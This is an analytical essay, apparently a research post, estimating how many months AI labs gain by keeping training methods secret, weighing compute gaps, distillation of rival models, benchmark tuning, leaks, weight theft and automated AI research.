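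The gap could also grow again. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Raschka's December measurement doesn't yet show the gap growing.

### From months to a compute multiplier

To compare a lag with a difference in compute, we need to know how quickly the leaders move. If g is the factor by which frontier effective compute grows each year and t is the lag in months, then:

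G = g^(t/12)

G is the gap in effective compute, and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year, and methods have plausibly improved by a factor of three to ten a year, so g is between about 12 and 50.

| Lag | Gap if g = 12 | Gap if g = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9× | 2.7× |
| 4 months | 2.3× | 3.7× |
| 6 months | 3.5× | 7.1× |
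| 7 months | 4.3× | 9.8× |
| 9 months | 6.4× | 18.8× |

We can check this without assuming a growth rate. Mozilla's 4.4-month lag corresponds to closed models completing tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. Whitfill and colleagues used an exponent of 0.45 for how task length responds to effective compute, so the gap in effective compute is 1.74^(1/0.45), or about 3.4×. This is within the range of 2.5× to 4.2× that the formula gives for a 4.4-month lag.

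ECI scores give a larger gap than time lags do. Ho, Denain and colleagues' work implies that ten times the compute is worth roughly 9 or 10 points on the index, if today's ECI is a stretched version of their original scale. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points in early 2026 would then be a 6× to 8× difference in compute, while a four-month lag converts to only 2.3× to 3.7×. The two can differ because a follower that matches a three-month-old model on the day a leader releases a new one is three months behind, however much better the new model is. By September the gap had fallen to 5 points, according to Mozilla, or about 3× to 4×.

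The growth rate, g, is the weakest part of the conversion. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI in September 2026, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. By the same rough conversion, that 16-point rise over about 13 months means effective compute grew 30× to 44× a year, which is within the assumed range. But g could be higher if progress has sped up as much as OpenAI's pretraining losses suggest. At 200× a year, three months of progress would multiply effective compute by 3.8, and seven months by 22.

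### What the compute gap leaves for secrets

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's advantage was larger still. Suppose for now that this tenfold difference in spending carries over to training compute. If R is the leader's advantage in compute and S is the advantage that its methods give it, then:

G = R × S

With R = 10 and a three-month gap of 1.9× to 2.7×, S is 0.19 to 0.27. Taken literally, this would make the followers' methods roughly four to five times as good as the leaders'. Even a seven-month lag gives an S of 0.43 to 0.98, which leaves the leaders with no advantage in methods.

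Anson Ho gives reasons to doubt that followers have better methods than the leading labs. Richer labs can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Copying can help followers match the leaders' methods, but it can't by itself put them ahead. Still, a shortage of chips does push followers towards efficiency, and DeepSeek developed a compressed form of attention and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Followers may also take risks that a frontier lab would avoid, because a failed experiment costs more when the training run is many times larger.

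Something else must therefore be narrowing the measured gap. The most obvious candidate is distillation, which lets followers train on the outputs of the leaders' models without learning how the leaders made them.

### How much distillation helps

If distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute by D, the formula becomes:

G = R × S / D

D should include only the gain that followers get over and above leaders, since leading labs also distill their own models.

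DeepSeek provided some of the clearest evidence when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1. These are the scores that Ho lists for three sets of problems, two in mathematics (AIME and MATH) and one in science (GPQA Diamond):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
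| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho estimates that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Because results differ this much between tests, relying on any one could be misleading. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% on the other two tests. The 32-billion-parameter model is less informative about compression because it does nearly as many operations per token as R1.

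Broader evidence suggests a more modest gain from distillation. Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2, beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats 6× as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, and their ECI scores differ by less than 5 points. However, mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

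Followers have also apparently used distillation on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It called distillation generally legitimate, but said these campaigns broke Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a congressional committee, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

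*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* reports that, by Anthropic's count, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a guess that Ho uses, that would be about 130 billion, 34 billion and 1.5 billion tokens. Distilling R1 into the Qwen models took only about 4 billion tokens, so MiniMax and Moonshot would have had more than enough for a similar distillation. DeepSeek's total looks too small to explain much of its progress, though it may have collected other data from OpenAI.

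These accusations are evidence that the companies collected outputs, but little evidence of how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI also benefit commercially if people believe their rivals succeed by copying.

One case suggests that followers don't need much access to the model they are catching up with. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected users because of its skill at building exploits, so Zhipu would have had trouble collecting its outputs at scale. Yet five months after the announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Zhipu could still have learned from other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had been available to ordinary customers since April. UK AISI counts GPT-5.5, along with Mythos Preview, as one of the largest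 jumps in cyber capability it has seen.

Distillation also has limits that more data won't remove. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. A follower probably also needs its own reinforcement learning, because a model learns some kinds of reasoning only through trial and error. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* points to continuous training on user feedback as another possible advantage for closed labs. A rival that knew the method would still need many customers to get the same advantage.

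In April 2026, Ho tentatively concluded that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. He thought trailing developers were unlikely to make up the rest through invention or copying, but didn't rule it out.

### Whether benchmarks flatter followers

A developer can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and distillation makes this easier because the teacher's answers can cover the same kinds of questions. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. At the growth rates used above, the lag on the private benchmarks corresponds to a 5× to 26× difference in effective compute.

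That is a large correction, but it rests on only about 110 data points, and the private benchmarks may test harder or less common skills as well as being secret. Kimi K3 is a counterexample. On AA-Briefcase, a private set of office tasks that require spreadsheets, presentations and other finished work, it ranked second to Claude Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). The difference between the top two ratings implies that Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons with Kimi K3.

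However, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, so extra work on each answer may have made up for weaker training.

Kimi K3 was far behind in cybersecurity. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it jointly for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Since Kimi K3 did well on a private test but badly here, tuning to public benchmarks can't fully explain why the lags differ. Followers also seem to catch up much sooner in some fields than in others.

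### Models that leaders keep to themselves

Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Fable 5 is a likely example, since it came out in June 2026 with the same pretraining loss that Mythos Preview had in April. If Mythos Preview was already about as capable as Fable 5, Ergo was seven or eight months behind at release instead of a little under six.

Each extra month of hidden lead multiplies the gap in effective compute by 1.2 to 1.4. Followers also take time to release their finished models, so the correction depends on how much longer the leaders wait, which can't be worked out from public release dates.

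### Spending compared with training compute

The tenfold figure dates from 2025 and includes compute for experiments and for serving customers, so the difference in compute for final training runs could be much smaller. It also doesn't cover Moonshot, which made the open-weight model with the shortest lag.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is about 17 times the estimate for Kimi K2.5. A Claude model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have used only about five times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and may have reduced the difference further, although the largest Claude models probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

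We can also compare individual models, which avoids relying on company spending. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI, a little below GPT-5's 150.0. GPT-5 was almost six months older and used about 11 times as much training compute, by an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. Kimi's lower score explains perhaps a factor of 1.5 of that gap, and six months of progress across the field explains another 1.7 to 3. That leaves a factor of about 2.5 to 4.5 unexplained. Distillation could account for it, and so could an overestimate of GPT-5's compute. Either way, the comparison doesn't suggest that OpenAI's methods in August 2025 were far ahead of Moonshot's.

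One of the few comparisons with good compute figures for both models supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, was trained with 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 140.8. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released 11 days earlier, was trained with 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 145.8. The confidence intervals overlap, so Alibaba's model may not have been better, but OpenAI's secrets clearly didn't give its model a large lead. However, OpenAI may have held back its best methods from a model that anyone could download and study.

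### The remaining advantage in methods

Rearranging the last formula gives S = G × D / R. The table uses the same range of growth rates, with 4× as an illustrative value for Ho's "several times".

| Lag | Leader's compute advantage (R) | Follower's gain from distillation (D) | Leader's advantage in methods (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10× | none | 0.2–0.3× |
| 3 months | 10× | 4× | 0.7–1.1× |
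| 3 months | 5× | 4× | 1.5–2.1× |
| 7 months | 10× | 4× | 1.7–3.9× |
| 9 months | 10× | 4× | 2.6–7.5× |
| 9 months | 5× | 4× | 5–15× |

The middle rows seem the most plausible, because distillation clearly helps followers and a three-month lag on public tests probably understates the gap. They suggest that a leading lab's methods are worth perhaps two to four times a follower's. Only the last row reaches even the low end of Aschenbrenner's prediction that secret methods would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. S also includes better data and engineering, so the part due to secret ideas should be smaller.

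A larger gain from distillation (D) would raise S without changing the lag. If D were 10×, a three-month lag and a tenfold compute gap would imply that the leaders' methods were 1.9 to 2.7 times as good as the followers'. Followers would then be close behind because they could learn from the leaders' products, even though the leaders' methods were still secret and valuable.

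## How much time withholding could buy

A lab whose methods are two to four times as good as a follower's has an advantage that the follower can outgrow. Suppose a secret has a compute multiplier of m, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year through bigger clusters and better published methods. Without the secret, the follower must wait until that growth has multiplied its effective compute by m:

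t = ln(m)/ln(g)

The result, t, is how many years later the follower reaches a given capability because it lacks the secret. It isn't the time the follower needs to catch up, since the leader keeps improving too. If both improve at the same rate, the follower stays t years further behind for as long as the secret is kept.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the yearly rates needed to work out g. Each year, a dollar buys 1.36 times as much computing, training methods and data improve 2.8×, and spending on the largest training runs grows 3×. If a developer's spending keeps pace with the leaders', all three rates apply, and they multiply to about 11. If its budget is fixed, only the first two apply, and they multiply to 3.8.

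An older example fits the lower figure. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell 200-fold in four years, which is also about 3.8× a year.

With g rounded to 12 and 4, the delays are:

| Follower | Secret worth 3× | Secret worth 10× |
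|---|---|---|
| Spending grows as fast as the leaders' (g = 12) | 5 months | 11 months |
| Fixed budget (g = 4) | 9.5 months | 20 months |

At g = 12, an overall advantage of two to four times delays a follower by three to seven months. Even that estimate could be too high. If training methods improve 10× a year, g for a well-funded follower is closer to 40, and the delays in the first row shrink to about 3.5 and 7.5 months.

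### When the secret gets out early

The formula assumes that the follower neither learns the method nor finds it again before it has outgrown the need for it. Suppose instead that there is a constant chance each month of the follower getting the method, so that the secret lasts T months on average. With t now in months, the average delay is:

T × (1 − exp(−t/T))

| Secret | Follower's growth (g) | Delay if it never gets out | Average delay if T = 12 months | Average delay if T = 6 months |
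|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12 | 5 months | 4.3 months | 3.5 months |
| 10× | 12 | 11 months | 7.2 months | 5.1 months |
| 3× | 4 | 9.5 months | 6.6 months | 4.8 months |
| 10× | 4 | 20 months | 9.7 months | 5.8 months |

Leaks matter most for the most valuable secrets. The longest delay is almost four times the shortest with perfect secrecy, but only 1.6 times the shortest if secrets last six months on average. Rivals had their own versions of reasoning training within months of o1's announcement, but may have needed about a year to get the full benefit. This suggests that a secret could plausibly last six to twelve months when rivals can see the method working. A subtle change to the training data could stay secret much longer.

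The follower also needs time to use what it learns. A three-month training run, Epoch AI's example, would add up to three months to these averages, but the total could not exceed the delay with perfect secrecy.

Some of the other assumptions also fail in practice. A rich follower doesn't have to wait for ordinary growth in compute. If it can get the chips, it can make up for a secret that triples compute efficiency by tripling the compute in its training run. Developers also release models at intervals, so a five-month delay could mean one missed release or none. And the follower may not be able to use the full efficiency gain, which matters a great deal when developers differ in size.

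The growth rate g depends partly on what others publish. Withholding one method hardly changes it, but if every leading lab withheld most of its discoveries for years, followers' methods would improve more slowly and all the delays would lengthen.

### Who is being delayed

Pilz, Heim and Brown divide developers into large compute investors, secondary actors with moderate budgets, and compute-limited actors such as individuals and academic groups. Better methods let smaller developers reach capabilities that only the largest once had, but they also let the largest reach new ones, so spreading a method widely doesn't by itself remove a large developer's lead. For the question of secrecy, it is more useful to distinguish a well-funded rival lab, a state with restricted access to chips, and a small group with a fixed budget.

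Suppose a secret is worth 10× to the leader, and its multiplier shrinks by a factor of 2.6 with each tenfold reduction in compute, as the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM did. The restricted state has a tenth of the leader's training compute and doubles it every year. If published methods improve 2.8× a year, g is 5.6.

| Recipient | Training compute relative to the leader | Growth (g) | Worth of the secret to the recipient | Delay from withholding it |
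|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | Equal | 12 | 10× | 11 months |
| Restricted state | 1/10 | 5.6 | 3.8× | 9 months |
| Small group | 1/1,000 | 4 | Less than 1× | None |

The rival lab could gain the most from this secret, but it is also the hardest to keep the secret from, because it hires from the same pool of researchers and can run experiments large enough to show the benefit. The estimate of 11 months is therefore optimistic.

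The secret is worth less to the state, but the state can't easily make up for not having it by buying more chips. It can still do its own research, and a shortage of chips gives it a reason to. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese companies turning to algorithmic and engineering solutions, including heavy use of mixture of experts, because they had less compute. Barnett thinks strong limits on compute could push researchers towards methods that need less of it. The state may also have an intelligence service that can steal the method.

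The small group would do worse with this leaked method than with the one it already uses. If its budget stayed fixed and computing became 1.36 times cheaper each year, the leaked method would take four or five years to become useful to it. By contrast, if a method for making small models efficient gave a 10× gain at the group's scale, withholding it would delay the group by 20 months.

Secrets of that kind may be common, since Mertens and colleagues found that company-specific advantages mattered most for small, cheap models. They note that the falling cost of such models also helps malicious users, though it doesn't necessarily give them the most advanced capabilities.

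However, a small group rarely needs to train a frontier model. With a thousandth of the leader's compute and a g of 4, the group would take about five years to train a model as capable as the leader's current one, even if it knew all the leader's current methods. Downloading a model is much faster. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

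The small group is therefore usually delayed until some larger developer releases a model with the capability it wants. Withholding a large-scale secret from a state or a rival lab can delay that release, and so protect against small groups that could never have used the secret themselves. Methods for small models matter directly only when no suitable weights are available, or when the group needs something that the released models can't do.

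### Crossing a threshold and staying ahead

A delay matters differently depending on whether the danger lies in a model being good enough or in its being better than someone else's. Fogelson and colleagues treat this as a question about how to measure capability. They compare developers whose spending grows every year with developers on a fixed budget, and ask whether the difference in performance disappears in the long run. If P(C) is performance at effective compute C, and b and a are the yearly growth factors of the richer and poorer developer, the difference disappears when:

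P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

C₀ is the effective compute both developers start with. Any measure with a maximum satisfies this condition whenever b > a > 1, because both developers eventually get close to the maximum. Under mild assumptions about its shape, a measure without a maximum satisfies the condition only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly.

Their example is two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually do almost as well as an expensive one. The other wants the model to complete the longest possible task alone, and for that purpose the expensive model's advantage can keep growing.

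They illustrate this with METR's time horizon, assuming a seven-month doubling time and a fixed-budget developer that was level with the frontier when GPT-4 came out. With their constants, the difference in success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls to 13 by the start of 2030. Over the same period, the frontier model's time horizon grows from about 7 times the other model's to 38 times. The numbers are stylized, not forecasts, but they come from a single trend, so the same gap in compute can appear to be closing when measured by success rates and widening when measured by time horizons.

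Helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, or reliably reproducing a known software vulnerability, is closer to the first engineer's case. Once a model can do either task well enough, further improvement adds less to the danger. Withholding methods can delay many developers from reaching that level, but not prevent it. But in a contest between attackers and defenders, or between two armies, relative advantage matters, so a secret can remain valuable even after the follower has passed every fixed threshold.

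In this model, secret progress lowers the growth rate for everyone else. Fogelson and colleagues write that it could slow catch-up substantially, but that the long-run result still holds unless shared progress in methods stops completely. By their own definition, though, cheaper hardware alone would be enough for the result to hold. Catching up could still take a very long time. The table shows how long a developer with a fixed budget would need to reach a capability that the frontier reaches in three years, if both start at the same level.

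| Share of progress in methods that others obtain | Yearly growth on a fixed budget | Time to match three years of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8× | 5.5 years |
| Half (on a logarithmic scale) | 2.3× | 8.9 years |
| None | 1.36× | 24 years |

So a steady flow of secrets would have far more effect than any single secret. The last row is unrealistic because it requires that nobody outside the frontier labs ever discovers, buys or steals a better method. The scenario in the second row would still be a big change, and it is the best argument that withholding could matter for years.

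### Whether secrets have compounded so far

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted this kind of compounding, with American labs moving years ahead if they could protect their secrets. If leading labs had built up a growing stock of valuable secret methods since they stopped publishing, and nothing had offset it, open-weight and Chinese models should have fallen further behind each year. Most measurements show their lag holding steady or shrinking. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the estimated gap between American and Chinese frontier models fell from 12–14 months to two or three while the US was tightening chip export controls.

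This is strong evidence that secrecy and export controls together haven't produced a widening lag, but weaker evidence that they achieved nothing. Without them, the lag might have disappeared. Leading labs may also be further ahead with models they haven't released, and distillation may be offsetting a growing advantage in methods.

Mertens and colleagues found that progress was partly shared and partly proprietary. The shared progress they measured occurred while leading labs were becoming much more secretive. But the researchers also think the proprietary gains mean that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

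### What a few months are good for

Aschenbrenner argues that the length of the lead affects safety. A leader with a lead of one or two years could slow down to deal with dangerous systems, but one with only one or two months would have to race. A lab's methods seem to be worth three to seven months, which falls between his two cases. That is enough time for a serious round of testing or to postpone one training run, but not for a multi-year research programme.

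Pilz, Heim and Brown describe a similar use for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it spreads to malicious actors, which they call the critical period. Developers can tell governments what their models can do, and governments can prepare defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The leader's stronger model may also help find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. This period has recently been short for cyberattack skills. GLM-5.3 showed strong exploit-writing abilities five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

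Five extra months could be very useful for repairing software that already has a maintainer and an update system. They would help much less where attack is easier than defence. In one of their examples, a strong model for predicting protein structure might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model. The time is also wasted if nobody uses it. If a lab keeps its methods secret but races against other American labs, its lead over China doesn't give it any more time to be cautious.

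Secrecy can also slow research. Aschenbrenner accepts that security might slow a lab's research by 10%, but prefers 90% of the speed with the secrets protected to full speed with everything stolen. For a lab whose methods improve 2.8× a year, working 10% more slowly would give up a factor of about 1.1 in a year, or two weeks at g = 12. That is a small loss if the protection preserves even a threefold advantage. But he points out that the slowdown puts the lab at a disadvantage against its competitors, while the benefit goes to the whole country.

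Another drawback of withholding is that it concentrates power. If performance has no practical ceiling, Fogelson and colleagues expect the few owners of very large clusters to dictate terms of use and deny others applications that would disadvantage the owners. But if a single misaligned frontier system could cause a catastrophe, having many developers at the frontier is alarming. Developers can also withhold methods from rivals while showing them to a regulator, so secrecy need not prevent oversight.

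### Secrecy alongside limits on compute

The case for withholding is much stronger if governments also limit training compute. *The Closing Window* examines an international agreement that would ban training runs above a threshold, monitor large clusters, and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. Followers' clusters would then stop growing, so they could advance only through better methods. With methods improving 2.8× a year, a secret worth 3× would delay them by 13 months rather than five, and one worth 10× by 27 months rather than 11.

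Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods, and a hidden cluster can perform only 10^24. Algorithmic progress would close that hundredfold gap in about four and a half years at 2.8× a year, or in two years at 10× a year. Halving either rate on a logarithmic scale would double the time. For this reason, *The Closing Window* concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research as well as on chips.

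*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) accordingly lists protecting algorithmic insights alongside securing model weights and limiting open releases. Another argument for withholding a method is that a lab can publish it later if secrecy turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can withdraw it once thousands of people have read it.

The most important methods to withhold under such an agreement may be ones with a compute multiplier of almost one, such as techniques for training a model across many distant clusters. These techniques save few operations, but they could let a developer split a banned run among sites too small to attract monitoring. Frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on them.

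Compute limits alone wouldn't keep methods scarce, because many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed only a few chips. Relatively few researchers can currently advance the frontier, so a government could track and interview them, but they could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. States would also have trouble proving to each other that they had no secret research programmes.

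### Outputs and weights

Distillation gives a follower much of a method's benefit even if the method stays secret. If distillation is worth as much as quadrupling a follower's training compute, it saves almost seven months at g = 12. That equals the upper estimate for the leaders' entire advantage in methods. A lab that kept its methods secret but sold unlimited access to its best model could therefore lose all the time it gained through secrecy.

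Labs can restrict this, though not completely. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop. Blocking suspicious accounts doesn't prevent a company from buying chat records from legitimate customers.

A successful crackdown could still have a visible effect. Ahmed's warning that Chinese models might fall nine months behind, from about three now, implies a 3.5× loss of effective compute at g = 12. Losing most of the benefit of distillation could account for that, even if the same people still knew the secrets. However, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts did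 not consider this the only explanation for the narrowing gap.

Stolen weights would remove the delay for a particular capability. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) cites a July incident in which Hacktron, a security start-up, got into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. The incident doesn't show Hacktron could have copied a frontier model, but an intelligence agency would have far more time and money to try.

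Protecting methods while leaving weights exposed would therefore achieve little. Protecting only the weights would achieve more, because someone who stole the methods would still have to train a model, which takes months and a lot of chips.

Supporters and critics of secrecy both cite the history of the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner recalls the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged colleagues in 1939 and 1940 not to publish results on nuclear fission that might help Nazi Germany. Asia Society points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Both examples are compatible with secrecy as a temporary measure. But a country that learned how to build a bomb still had to produce the material for each one, while a thief can copy a stolen model any number of times.

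### When AI does the research

Leading labs could accumulate secrets much faster if AI systems did more of their research. Pilz, Heim and Brown raised this possibility in 2023, noting that a large developer could deploy more and better automated researchers than its rivals. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests something like this may have begun.

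Suppose everyone's methods had been improving 2.8× a year, and automation then doubled the leader's rate on a logarithmic scale, to 7.8×. If the leader withheld the extra discoveries and followers had no similar automation, the leader's advantage would grow 2.8-fold every year. For a follower with a g of 12, that would add about five months to the delay each year. Secrets would then compound as Aschenbrenner predicted.

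But followers will have automated researchers too, perhaps only a few months later. In Greenblatt's formula, research labour has an exponent of 0.55, so ten times as much labour with the same research compute makes progress 3.5 times as fast. A method that would have taken a follower a year to rediscover would then take three to four months. *The Closing Window* adds that automation would make limits on research much harder to enforce, because tracking and interviewing scientists does little to restrain software that can do their work.

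The leader would then have more secrets, but each would last less time. On a logarithmic scale, its private advantage is the rate at which it finds new secrets multiplied by how long they last. A lab whose unpublished discoveries are worth 3× a year and stay secret for a year has a 3× advantage. If automation raises the rate to 9× a year but halves how long each secret lasts, the advantage is still 3× (the square root of 9). Followers would make up that advantage sooner, because they would be improving faster. If their methods also improved 7.8× a year, a 3× advantage would delay them by less than four months instead of five, although more progress would happen in each of those months.

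Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much compute it takes to make the remaining discoveries. An automated researcher with a modest cluster could probably find more innovations like the low-compute ones in Barnett's catalogue. If the important gains appear only in large experiments, followers would have plenty of ideas but no way to test them. Epoch AI's Ho leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck, but thinks this may be less true for improving data, so an AI system that builds good reinforcement learning problems might need less compute to make progress.

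Automated researchers also need chips to run. By Greenblatt's formula, a developer with equally good human researchers and a tenth of the leader's research compute progresses at about 35% of the leader's pace. If AI systems do the research instead, a tenth of the chips also means about a tenth of the labour, and the pace drops to 10%. This assumes that both developers have equally good AI systems and divide their chips the same way.

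The same calculation applies to the theft of an automated researcher. Aschenbrenner fears that China could use a stolen one to automate its own research, eliminating any American lead. The theft would erase the lead at first, but a thief with a tenth of the chips would start falling behind again almost immediately. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a similar scenario, in which China steals both methods and weights but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less compute, though this is a forecast rather than evidence. Anthropic also calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models, but it has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

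Even if the developer later regained its lead, the thief would still have a system able to do dangerous research, and might run it less cautiously, knowing it was about to fall behind.
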